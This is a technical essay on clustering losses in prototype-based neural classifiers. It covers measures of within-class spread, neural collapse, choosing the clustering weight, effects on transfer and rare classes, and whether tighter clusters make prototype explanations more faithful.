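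Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the classification error in terms of the ratio V. If two classes have equal variance and the network chooses the nearer class mean, it misclassifies at most a fraction 4V of each class. The error is therefore at most 25% when V is 0.0625, and at most about 6% when V is 0.0156. The bound is loose, since the network in the example would make no mistakes.

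Galanti and colleagues also worked out when a low value on training data carries over to new samples of the same classes. With high probability,

V(new data) ≤ (V(training data) + B)(1 + A)².

The terms A and B here are error allowances, not the two classes. They depend on the errors in estimating each class's mean and average squared length from the training samples, relative to the distance between the class means. If both errors are 0.1 for each class in the example, A is 0.05 and B is about 0.032, so a training value of 0.0625 guarantees only that the value on new data is below about 0.104. These errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples would lower the limit to about 0.082. The guarantee is weakest for small classes and for classes whose means are close together, so held-out data matters most for them.

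The ratio does not depend on the direction of the spread. Suppose each class has two samples, 2.5 units to the left and right of its mean. Class A then has a sample at (2.5, 0), which is closer to class B's mean at (4, 0) than to its own, and half of all the samples are on the wrong side of the boundary. If the samples are instead 2.5 units above and below the means, they are all on the correct side. V is 0.39 in both cases.

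With more than two classes, each pair has its own value, and the average can hide a single bad pair. Nine classes make 36 pairs. If 35 of them have a value of 0.05 and one has a value of 1, the average is only 0.08, so the worst pair's value is worth reporting separately.

If a network has several prototypes per class, the ratio can be computed for each prototype. The numerator becomes the mean squared distance from samples to their own prototype, and the denominator becomes the squared distance from that prototype to the nearest prototype of another class. This treats the acting reviews and the joke reviews as two tight groups instead of one loose class.

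### Neural collapse and its measure

Classifiers tend to tighten their classes even without a clustering loss. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training sample correctly. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews the research and lists four properties that develop together:

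- The embeddings of each class concentrate around their class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and as far apart from one another as possible. Seen from the centre, two class means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and nine are about 97 degrees apart.
- The final layer's weights line up with the class means.
- The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

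Kothapalli measures the last property by counting the samples for which the network's answer differs from the class with the nearest mean. If there are many, measures based on class means are a poor guide to how that network classifies samples.

The standard measure of the first property uses two covariance matrices, which record variance in every direction at once. Σ_W describes how samples vary around their class means, and Σ_B how the class means vary around their common centre. With C classes, the measure is

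tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where class means differ and gives zero in all others. In the example, Σ_W has ½ and ½ on its diagonal and Σ_B has 4 and 0. The pseudo-inverse has ¼ and 0, the product has ⅛ and 0, and dividing the trace by two classes gives 0.0625. This equals the normalised variance only because exactly half of the variance happens to lie along the line between the class means.

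Unlike the normalised variance, this measure depends on direction. It is 0.78 when samples lie 2.5 units to the left and right of their means, and 0 when they lie 2.5 units above and below. This makes it a better guide to confusion between classes but a worse one to the quality of explanations, because texts that differ widely in a direction the measure ignores may have little in common with the prototype meant to represent them. C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions, so for nine classes and embeddings of 768 numbers, the measure leaves out all spread in at least 760 dimensions.

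The pseudo-inverse can also make the measure unstable. If a third class with the same arrangement of samples is added around (2, 0), halfway between the other two, it shares a sample position with each of them, yet the measure stays at 0.0625. If the third class then moves up by 0.01 units, the measure jumps to about 7,500, because the class means now differ very slightly in the vertical direction and the pseudo-inverse divides by that tiny difference. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, use a simpler ratio, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), mainly because it is easier to analyse mathematically. This ratio also stays at about 0.375 when the third class moves. For two classes of equal size, it is always four times the normalised variance, so it also ignores direction.

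Real networks approach complete collapse but do not reach it. Tirer and colleagues note that in published experiments the measures stop falling at some level above zero, which depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training settings. This is partly because the last layers are limited by what the earlier layers pass on. Zhu and colleagues found that substantial variation remained within classes on ImageNet.

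Neural collapse makes the effect of a clustering loss harder to measure, because longer training alone may tighten a network's clusters. A fair baseline is a network trained for the same length of time with λc = 0. Sourati and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy no longer improves, so their networks with different clustering weights may have trained for different lengths of time.

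### Separation by angle

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measure class separation with cosine distance:

separation index = 1 − (mean cosine distance within classes) / (mean cosine distance over all pairs).

At an index of 1, all embeddings of a class point in the same direction, and different classes point in different directions. At an index of 0, samples of the same class are no closer in angle than samples in general. Unlike the other measures, the index rises as classes become tighter.

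In the example, the index is only 0.32 because class A surrounds the origin, so its samples point in four different directions even though they are close together. Shifting both classes 2 units to the left, which puts their centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), raises the index to 0.90 without changing any Euclidean distance between points. The index therefore suits networks that compare embeddings by angle, but it can be misleading for networks with Euclidean prototypes.

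The table compares the measures on the original example, before any shift.

| Measure | Original | All coordinates halved | Only distances to prototypes halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to prototype | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-class variance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
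| tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Separation index | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The best default is to report the normalised variance, both on average and for the worst pair of classes. The mean raw distance is also worth reporting because it shows whether the space has shrunk.

A network that scores better on these measures can be worse for some purposes. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, eight times each. Every loss that gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy also separated the classes more. One of these, a cosine loss, raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%. But when the researchers froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their embeddings to recognise car models, accuracy was 60.3% with cross-entropy and 36.7% with the cosine loss. The tighter classes had lost differences between images that were unnecessary for the ImageNet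 task but needed to recognise car models. Several prototypes per class are meant to display differences of this kind. The choice of loss mostly affected the last few layers, so spread in the final embedding is a poor guide to what the earlier layers represent.

### What normalised distances leave out

Some networks transform their distances before using them, and the transformed values can be useless for measuring spread. Das and colleagues apply instance normalisation, which takes each sample's distances to the prototypes, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Distances of 1, 3 and 5 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do distances of 10, 30 and 50 or of 101, 103 and 105. The normalised values show which prototypes are nearer than others, but not how far away any of them is.

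This normalisation step made Das and colleagues' prototypes more distinct, probably because a clustering loss computed from normalised distances favours prototypes that differ from one another. With m prototypes, the smallest normalised distance is at least −√(m − 1), and it reaches that bound only when one prototype is closest to the sample and all the others are equally far away. If two prototypes coincide near the sample, the minimum can't get as low. The loss doesn't favour short distances as such, because doubling every distance leaves it unchanged. The same λc can thus have very different effects on spread in two networks if only one of them normalises distances.

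### The published spread figures for text classifiers

Sourati and colleagues found that raising λc to 10 made their text classifiers easier to attack, and they suggest that strong clustering reduces the diversity of the embeddings. As evidence, they report the mean and standard deviation of "(transformed) distances between prototypes and samples", which are (−0.24 ± 1.7) × 10⁻⁷ at λc = 0.9 and (−0.18 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁶ at λc = 10. They interpret the values at λc = 10 as showing smaller distances.

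The printed numbers do not support that reading. The exponents differ, so the standard deviation at λc = 10 is about nine times larger than at λc = 0.9, and the mean is 7.5 times further from zero. The mean at λc = 10 is smaller only in that it is more negative. Swapping the two exponents would make the numbers match the text, so they may be misprinted.

The transformation must have subtracted something, because the means are negative and an average of distances cannot be. A misprint would not explain the negative means, and neither would rounding. Rounding can produce a slightly negative squared distance when an embedding and a prototype almost coincide, but if that were true of every pair, all the embeddings would lie at one point and the network could not tell classes apart.

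Instance normalisation may explain the printed means, though this is an inference. Sourati and colleagues followed Das and colleagues' model in choosing 0.9 as a clustering weight, and they may have adopted its normalisation too. In theory, each sample's normalised distances average exactly zero. In practice, the usual 32-bit number format has a relative precision of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the computed average is a tiny positive or negative number. The printed means are about that size. If normalisation produced them, they are rounding errors and carry no information about spread.

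The standard deviations are harder to explain this way, because normalisation gives each sample's distances a standard deviation of 1, not 10⁻⁷. The printed values would make sense if the researchers first averaged each sample's normalised distances and then took the standard deviation of those averages, which would again measure rounding error. Such errors grow when a sample's distances to the prototypes are large but nearly equal, because subtracting the mean then removes most of the accurate digits. Nearly equal distances could indicate duplicate prototypes, so the larger figure at λc = 10 might reflect a real change in the network, but it would still not measure how far samples lie from their prototypes.

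Even raw distances would have been hard to interpret if they covered every pair of sample and prototype, as the description suggests. In the two-class example, the distances from all samples to both prototypes have a mean of 2.53 and a standard deviation of 1.61. Halving the spread around each prototype lowers the mean only to 2.26, because half of the distances are to the wrong prototype and hardly change. It also raises the standard deviation to 1.78, because the gap between the short and long distances widens. With 16 prototypes, only one distance in 16 would be to the sample's own prototype, so the mean would change even less.

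Sourati and colleagues released software with the published paper, and the code that computes the distances should show which transformation they used. Testing their explanation directly would require measuring, at each clustering weight, the raw distance from each held-out text to its own prototype and the separation between classes. The attack results do not depend on the spread figures, so the finding that a high λc was associated with weaker robustness stands. Whether the embeddings in those networks were more tightly clustered has not been measured.

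## Setting the clustering weight and checking accuracy

Published clustering weights differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Wen and colleagues used 0.003 for faces, Oscar Li and colleagues used 0.05 for digits, and Sourati and colleagues used values as high as 10 for text. The best value depends on the length of the embeddings, the distance measure, the form of the clustering term and the data, so a weight from another paper is only a starting point.

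### Running a sweep

A sweep trains the same network at a series of weights. One weight has to be zero, as a baseline for judging whether the clustering term helped. The rest should rise by a roughly constant factor, for example 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on up to 10. Nine equally spaced weights up to 10 would start at 1.1 and miss the values that worked for faces and digits. If training takes a lot of compute, a first pass with 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 can find the promising region, and a second pass can test more weights within it. If the best weight is the largest one tried, the range was too narrow.

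Each weight needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the network's starting point and the order of the training data, because the noise between runs can exceed the effect of the loss. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) reports averages over 100 runs of a classifier of small photographs. An extra loss term raised average accuracy from 89.71% to 89.90%, but the best single run with the term was 1.3 points above the 89.90% average. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/3), or about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.3 points between two weights could easily be noise.

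Researchers should choose the weight on validation data and keep the test data for the final comparison. If ten weights are equally good, the highest score among them will still be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. Kornblith and colleagues held out 50,046 training images, chose the settings for each loss with three runs per setting, and then trained the eight networks per loss that they reported. Wen and colleagues instead compared weights on Labeled Faces in the Wild and reported their main result on the same benchmark. That probably overstates center loss's accuracy a little, but it can't explain a gain of 1.9 points, since the standard error with 6,000 pairs of photographs is about 0.2 points. Accuracy also rose on the YouTube videos, where they did not compare weights.

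Sourati and colleagues tried three clustering weights, λc = 0, 0.9 and 10, which are too few to locate the optimum. Suppose accuracy were 90%, 91% and 88% at these weights. Even if the true curve has a single peak, the peak could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 10, a range that includes every weight in the face experiments. A parabola passes exactly through any three such points, so we can't tell from them whether the curve has a peak or a plateau, or whether the differences are only noise.

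The results are easiest to read as curves of spread and accuracy against the weight, with zero plotted separately because a log axis cannot include it. The measure of spread should not depend on scale; normalised variance is one such measure. Plotting training accuracy as well helps to explain a drop in validation accuracy. If both fall together, the clustering term is probably overriding cross-entropy. If only validation accuracy falls, the network still fits its training data, but the tighter clusters have not carried over to new inputs.

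Wen and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy was clearly worst at 0 and largely stable across a wide range of other weights. Their follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study on Center Loss for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), repeated the sweep and added a harder test, which measures how often the system correctly identifies a known person when it may wrongly accept only 1% of strangers. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on pairs from 98.38% to 99.30%, the best in the sweep, but increased the identification rate only from 63.88% to 64.74%. Another weight gave a rate of 73.07%, so the best weight depends on what the classifier is for.

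### Why moderate tightening can raise accuracy

Tightening clusters improves accuracy when classes overlap. Suppose two class means are 4 units apart and the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution along the line between them. With a standard deviation of 1.5, about 9% of samples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. The error falls to 2.3% with a standard deviation of 1, and to 0.003% with 0.5. Further tightening can then improve accuracy very little, which is one reason to expect a plateau. The calculation applies to new inputs only if they are as tightly clustered as the training samples.

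The gains are smaller in ordinary classification than in face recognition. Zhu and colleagues used center loss as a baseline and found that it raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 75.2% to 75.8% on ImageNet. Face recognition probably benefits more because it compares embeddings directly, so any spread can cause an error. In ordinary classification, the trained final layer can ignore spread in directions that don't separate the classes.

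There must also be some spread within classes for the clustering term to remove. Zhu and colleagues found that, without a clustering term, the typical distance from a sample to its class mean was only 0.00075 times the length of the mean on handwritten digits, but about 0.33 times on ImageNet. Text classifiers also seem to have spread to remove. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked neural collapse in BERT on two text datasets and in ResNet-50 on two image datasets, with three seeds each, and found no strong evidence of it within the usual length of training.

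Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for tightening. They prove an upper limit on a classifier's error that includes a term proportional to

√( Σₖ (‖μₖ‖² + sₖ²) / γₖ² ),

where μₖ is the mean of class k, sₖ² is its within-class variance and γₖ is the margin that the training loss demands for that class. Less spread lowers the limit, but not by much. At the ImageNet ratio of 0.33, sₖ² is about 11% of ‖μₖ‖², so removing all the spread would lower this term by only about 5%. The overlap between classes is a more convincing explanation of the gains.

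### Why strong tightening can lower accuracy

A large weight leaves cross-entropy with little influence. In the earlier two-class sketch, cross-entropy pushes an embedding with a strength of at most 1, while the clustering term pulls with a strength of 2λc times the distance to the prototype. The clustering pull is therefore always stronger at distances above 1/(2λc), which is 0.56 units at λc = 0.9 and 0.05 units at λc = 10. Even when the two forces point the same way, cross-entropy fades once the network classifies a sample correctly and confidently, while the clustering term keeps acting on every sample that isn't exactly on its prototype. All samples share the encoder's weights, so at λc = 10 most of each update may go into tightening classes that the network already gets right.

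If the clustering weight λc is large enough, the total loss can be lower when the network stops separating the classes. Suppose the network can't reduce the mean squared distance to the prototypes below v while keeping the classes apart. Its total loss is then at least λc × v plus the cross-entropy. If all embeddings and prototypes move to a single point, the clustering loss is zero and the network gives each of C equally common classes a probability of 1/C, so the cross-entropy is ln C, or about 2.2 for nine classes. If v is 0.5 and the working classifier's cross-entropy is 0.2, the single point has the lower loss whenever λc is above 4. Training won't necessarily find that solution, and a separation term raises its loss, but a weight of 10 would favour moving towards it.

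Hard and mislabelled samples cause a different problem, because the clustering term pulls harder on embeddings farther from their prototype. If a negative film review is mislabelled positive and its embedding is at −2, with the positive prototype at +2, the clustering term pulls it eight times as hard as a correctly labelled review half a unit from the prototype. Cross-entropy also pushes it the wrong way, but never with a strength above 1. To bring the review to the positive prototype, the encoder has to memorise features peculiar to that text, and this may also move similar negative reviews towards the positive prototype.

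Wen and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2016. Their method updates each centre in small steps so that a few wrong labels do not move it far, but the clustering term still pulls mislabelled samples towards the wrong centre.

### Allowing some spread

A clustering term can also stop penalising samples once they are close enough to the centre of their class. Wen and colleagues (2019) replaced the central point of each class with a ball of radius ρ and penalised only samples outside it, by their distance to its edge. They kept the weight at 0.01 and varied the radius.

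| Radius ρ | Accuracy on pairs | Identification rate | Mean distance to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.30% | 64.74% | 12.05 |
| 10 | 99.33% | 73.42% | 16.18 |
| 20 | 99.35% | 77.15% | 22.09 |
| 25 | 99.35% | 79.32% | 25.39 |

The identification rate rose by 14.6 points while the mean distance doubled. Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to better handling of hard samples, because the furthest sample was 3.31 times the mean distance from its centre at ρ = 0 and only 2.32 times at ρ = 25. In absolute terms, however, its distance grew from about 40 units to about 59. They did not report the distances between centres, so the classes may have become looser or the whole space may have grown. The best radius for identification was the largest one tried, so a larger one might have done better.

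Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea on CIFAR-100. Their term penalises the squared distance between two samples of the same class, mainly when it exceeds a threshold set at the typical value for an average class, so it acts mostly on classes more scattered than average. It raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.3%, while a version with a threshold of zero reached 71.6%. Both experiments suggest trying a tolerance before dropping a clustering term that lowers accuracy.

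### Subclasses and new tasks

Accuracy on the training labels can stay high while the embeddings lose information that those labels don't require. If a clustering term merges reviews that praise the acting with reviews that praise the jokes, the classifier can still label both as positive, but its embeddings are less useful for any task that needs to distinguish them.

Kornblith and colleagues showed how far the two kinds of accuracy can diverge. They also varied the temperature of one of the nine losses described in the previous section, a cosine loss. It scores each class by the cosine between the embedding and the class's weight vector, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine advantage of 0.1 gives the right class a lead of 10 in the scores. At 0.08 the lead is only 1.25, so the network has to separate the classes by larger angles to become equally confident. They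 then tested the frozen embeddings on new tasks, as before. All figures except the temperature and the separation index are accuracies in per cent.

| Temperature | Separation index | ImageNet | Car models | Flower species | Cat and dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0 | 58.5 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 82.2 | 91.7 |
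| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 72.7 | 91.0 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 89.3 |

ImageNet accuracy hardly changes between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, but accuracy on car models falls by 19 points. Temperature changes the same geometry as the clustering weight λc, so a sweep of λc that measured only ImageNet accuracy could easily miss a similar drop.

Accuracy on cat and dog breeds fell much less, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the final layer on ImageNet's own classes with only 40,000 images, the networks with greater class separation did better. They conclude that such embeddings are overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. Retraining the whole network mostly reverses the damage. After they did this on car models, the cosine loss and ordinary cross-entropy both reached 91.3%.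 The drop in transfer accuracy therefore matters most to someone who plans to reuse the embeddings without retraining the encoder.

Supervised contrastive learning trains an encoder by pulling together the embeddings of samples with the same label and pushing apart those with different labels. In the extreme case, this can cause class collapse, where the subclasses within a class become indistinguishable. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) counters this with a loss term that spreads out the samples of each class and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input and so has to keep details that the labels don't capture.

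*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) found that timing matters, because models learned some subclasses early in training and later unlearned them. Some solutions that minimise the loss keep the subclasses apart, but the paper proves that the solution with the smallest weights does not. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) works out how the method's settings determine the variance within and between classes. Settings that balanced the two improved transfer to new tasks.

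Checking for subclasses requires finer labels for a few hundred samples, such as whether a positive review is mainly about the acting or the jokes. A simple classifier trained on the frozen embeddings then shows whether the distinction has survived. Because the network can unlearn subclasses during training, it is worth checking saved checkpoints as well as the final network.

### Controlling collapse layer by layer

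More recent experiments deliberately vary how tight the classes are. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes. In the encoder, an extra loss term pushed each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, while two layers with frozen weights after the encoder, together called the projector, encouraged the classes to collapse. The researchers then tested the encoder and projector embeddings on the original classes and on eight other datasets. In the table, a lower collapse measure means tighter classes.

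| Network | Embedding | Collapse measure | Error on training classes | Error on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 20.1% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 33.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 32.0% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the tighter embedding was better for the training classes and worse for new ones. It was also better at flagging images that belonged to none of the training classes. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of tightness, because the projector comes later in the network, and later layers tend to be more specialised.

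Comparisons between whole networks give more mixed results. An ordinary VGG17 had an error of 49.5% on the new datasets, compared with 41.9% for the method, which did 0.4 points worse on the training classes. Much of this gain may come from another change, because Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch, with a version that doesn't depend on the batch. When they kept batch normalisation, the error on new datasets was 52.0%, worse than for the ordinary network, although the classes in the encoder were less collapsed. For ViT-Tiny, the method barely changed the error on new datasets. The best evidence that tightness itself has an effect comes from two VGG17 networks that differed only in the term that spreads embeddings out. The network with the term had less collapse in its encoder and did better on both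 the training classes and the new datasets.

Tight classes do not always harm transfer. Galanti and colleagues proved that collapse can extend to classes absent from training if the network was trained on many classes with many samples each, and the new classes come from the same distribution as the old ones. A simple classifier then needs only a few examples of each new class. The poor results on car models are compatible with this, because car models differ in ways that ImageNet's labels mostly do not capture.

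*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a more precise condition for encoders trained without labels. For a new task to be learned from a few examples, the embeddings need to be tight only in the directions that separate that task's classes. Spread in other directions does no harm and may be necessary for a different task. A clustering loss based on Euclidean distance penalises spread equally in all directions, including those where it does no harm.

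One way to avoid the conflict is to cluster a copy of the encoder's embeddings more tightly and keep the originals unchanged. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) does this in a stage between a frozen encoder and the final classifier. The ratio of within-class to between-class scatter in the training data determines when to stop tightening, so the validation data can be used for other choices. In a prototype-based network, the equivalent would be to apply the clustering loss to an added layer and keep the encoder's own output for other tasks.

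### Mixing classes in the hidden layers

Frosst and colleagues went further and rewarded the network for mixing the classes in its hidden layers. They measured the mixing with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced in 2007. For a batch of b samples with representations xᵢ in some layer, it is

L_snn = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) over the other samples of class yᵢ, divided by the same sum over all other samples ].

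The ratio is the probability of picking a neighbour from the same class when closer samples are more likely to be picked. The temperature T sets how quickly a neighbour's chance of being picked falls with distance. Suppose a sample has one neighbour of its own class at distance 1 and one of another class at distance 2. With T = 1, the ratio is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or 0.95, and the sample's loss is 0.05. If both neighbours are at distance 1, the classes are fully mixed around that sample and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

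Adding this loss with a negative weight rewards mixing. On handwritten digits, average accuracy over four runs rose from 98.82% to 99.16%, and on small pictures of clothing from 90.25% to 91.06%. The averages printed for a fourth dataset, house numbers, can't be right, because they are higher than the best single runs and identical to those for the small photographs. Frosst and colleagues also ran an automated search of 64 training runs over positive and negative weights, and the search settled on large negative ones. They report test accuracy for this search, so the gain at the chosen weight may be slightly overstated.

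A clustering loss on the final embedding is consistent with these results, because Frosst and colleagues found that mixing helps the layers that extract features but not the last one before classification. They suggest that mixed layers group inputs by properties that several classes share, which later layers can combine to tell the classes apart. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) shows theoretically that a middle layer whose representations depend less on the labels tends to have a higher soft nearest neighbour loss. Adding a clustering term to several layers therefore risks lower accuracy than adding it only to the final embedding.

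With a positive weight, the same loss is an alternative clustering term that can preserve subclasses, because it only requires each sample to be close to some others of its class. Frosst and colleagues started with two separate groups of points in each class, minimised the loss directly, and found that both groups remained.

### Rare and hard classes

Overall accuracy can also hide a large drop in accuracy on a small class. If a class makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. In theory, small classes are at particular risk, because tight training clusters carry over least reliably to new inputs when a class has few training samples.

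The available experiments do not show that such classes lose accuracy first. Zhu and colleagues varied the weight of their compactness term from 0 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100, and accuracy in the weakest third of classes peaked at about 0.5, the same weight that was best overall. These classes were hard rather than rare, since every class had the same number of samples. On a version of the dataset with very unequal class sizes, adding their method to a standard correction for the imbalance raised accuracy in the weakest third of classes from 15.6% to 18.9%. However, the method also changes the margins in the classification loss, so the gain may not come from the compactness term.

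A sweep over the clustering weight should report accuracy for each class, with enough test samples per class to detect real changes. If a rare class has 50 test samples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 6 points, so a 5-point drop may be due to chance.

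## Checking whether tighter clusters make explanations better

A prototype network explains a prediction by showing the training examples closest to the prototypes it relied on. Das and colleagues call such explanations faithful by design because the final layer of their propaganda detector receives only distances to prototypes. But readers see a training example instead of the prototype itself, and this can mislead them.

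Suppose the nearest training example lies 0.5 units from the prototype and the input lies 3 units from it. By the triangle inequality, the input and the example are between 2.5 and 3.5 units apart, so the network doesn't represent them as very similar. If tightening brings the input within 0.5 units of the prototype, the input is at most 1 unit from the example. "This review resembles that one" then fairly describes what the network computed. The examples also represent their group better, because few members of a tight group differ much from those at its centre.

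This argument is only about distances in embedding space, so it doesn't establish that people would see the resemblance or that the nearest prototype determined the prediction.

### Similarity as people see it

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet, the image-patch network of Chen and colleagues, finds the same things similar as people do. In one example, the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a photograph. The researchers then searched for a tiny change to the pixels that would move the match to the bird's stomach. The search maximised

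(mean similarity to the prototype at the new location) − (mean similarity at the old location).

The attack used 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and no pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range. It counted as successful on an image if it could move any of the image's five best-matching prototypes. It succeeded on 99.5% of 200 images with one encoder and 93% with another, although the network still named the right species. Adversarial training cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

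In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, they compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, a change that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNet on the compressed and original photographs together. With the smallest encoder, accuracy was 80.2% when photographs of the same 100 species were compressed at test time, but 44.8% on the original photographs, where similarity to the best-matching prototypes also often dropped sharply. The network had probably learned to use compression as a clue, since knowing whether a photograph is compressed rules out half of the species. The explanations didn't show this, because they only matched one bird part to another.

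Tighter clusters would not correct that kind of error. Compressed photographs could lie very close to their prototype because of artefacts that people would not notice in the examples. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a clustering loss does not guarantee human-like similarity, but they kept the clustering weight at 0.8 throughout, so their results do not show whether a different weight would have helped.

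### Human ratings of prototypes

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked online workers to judge explanations from six prototype classifiers. The images came from three datasets, one of birds, one of cars, and one of dogs, cats and related animals. In one test, participants decided whether the region marked by a prototype was a relevant and identifying part of the subject. In another, they decided whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new image showed the same thing. In a third, they guessed the network's answer from its ten most active prototypes. The table gives the results in per cent.

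| Classifier | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Network's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

For every classifier, participants rejected most of the matches, even though the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction. Almost all of TesNet's prototypes made sense on their own, but fewer than half of its matches did, so a clear prototype doesn't guarantee a convincing match.

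The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because participants could often answer without finding any resemblance between the pictures. They saw a class number and a match rating next to each prototype, so they could pick the number that came up most. The test also left out images for which the top ten prototypes alone would have changed the network's answer. For ProtoPool on the bird dataset, the top ten kept the answer the same for only 12% of images.

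SPARROW is the most directly relevant to clustering. It extends ProtoPNet with one term that pulls prototypes as close as possible to samples and another that makes prototypes differ from one another. Participants rated it below ProtoPNet on all three tests. This is only weak evidence against tightening clusters, because SPARROW changes two terms at once and mainly moves the prototypes rather than the samples.

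The way software displays a match can also mislead. ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the matching area, but Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the rectangle included part of the bird even though the network had responded to the background. They outlined the area of strong response instead. Maximilian Li and colleagues add that the underlying similarity map often has only 7 × 7 cells, so the smooth shading in an enlarged version is probably an artefact.

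### When a class has only its label to show

If a class collapses completely, all its samples lie at the same point and are equally close to the prototype, so a search for the five nearest examples returns five arbitrary members of the class. These examples show only that the network classified the review as positive, which the reader already knows from the prediction. Even if the collapse is incomplete, the ranking in a very tight class may depend on differences too small to be meaningful.

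Davoodi and colleagues found a related problem when they trained TesNet with one prototype for each of seven animal classes. The model reached about 88% accuracy, but its prototypes looked very little like the image regions they matched. A classifier only needs each input to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, so one prototype can work for a whole class without looking like most of its members.

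Some classes have no common pattern for examples to show. The propaganda detector of Das and colleagues uses 19 prototypes for propaganda and one for all other sentences. Those other sentences share only the absence of propaganda, so showing someone five of them doesn't explain why a sixth isn't propaganda. Tightening that cluster may help the classifier, but it can't give the examples a common theme.

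Even when a group has a theme, its centre may not show what it is. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blue jay prototype, which could stand for the bird's colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers. A single point cannot show which. The paper's network, ProtoFlow, makes each prototype a Gaussian distribution, with a centre and a separate width in each direction. The encoder is invertible, so the researchers can draw points from the distribution and turn them back into images. If the colour stays constant across these images while the shape varies, the prototype probably stands for colour.

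An invertible encoder also cannot send two different inputs to exactly the same point. The density it assigns to an input x is

p(x) = p_emb(f(x)) × |det(∂f/∂x)|,

where f is the encoder, p_emb is the density in embedding space and the last factor measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. Suppose that in one dimension the encoder shrinks everything by a factor of ten and the prototype's width shrinks with it. The density in embedding space becomes ten times higher, the last factor becomes ten times smaller, and p(x) stays the same. Merely shrinking the space therefore gains nothing on this measure. Carmichael and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of other prototype networks. The drawback is that an invertible encoder needs an embedding at least as long as its input, so the method can't simply be added to an existing encoder that compresses its input.

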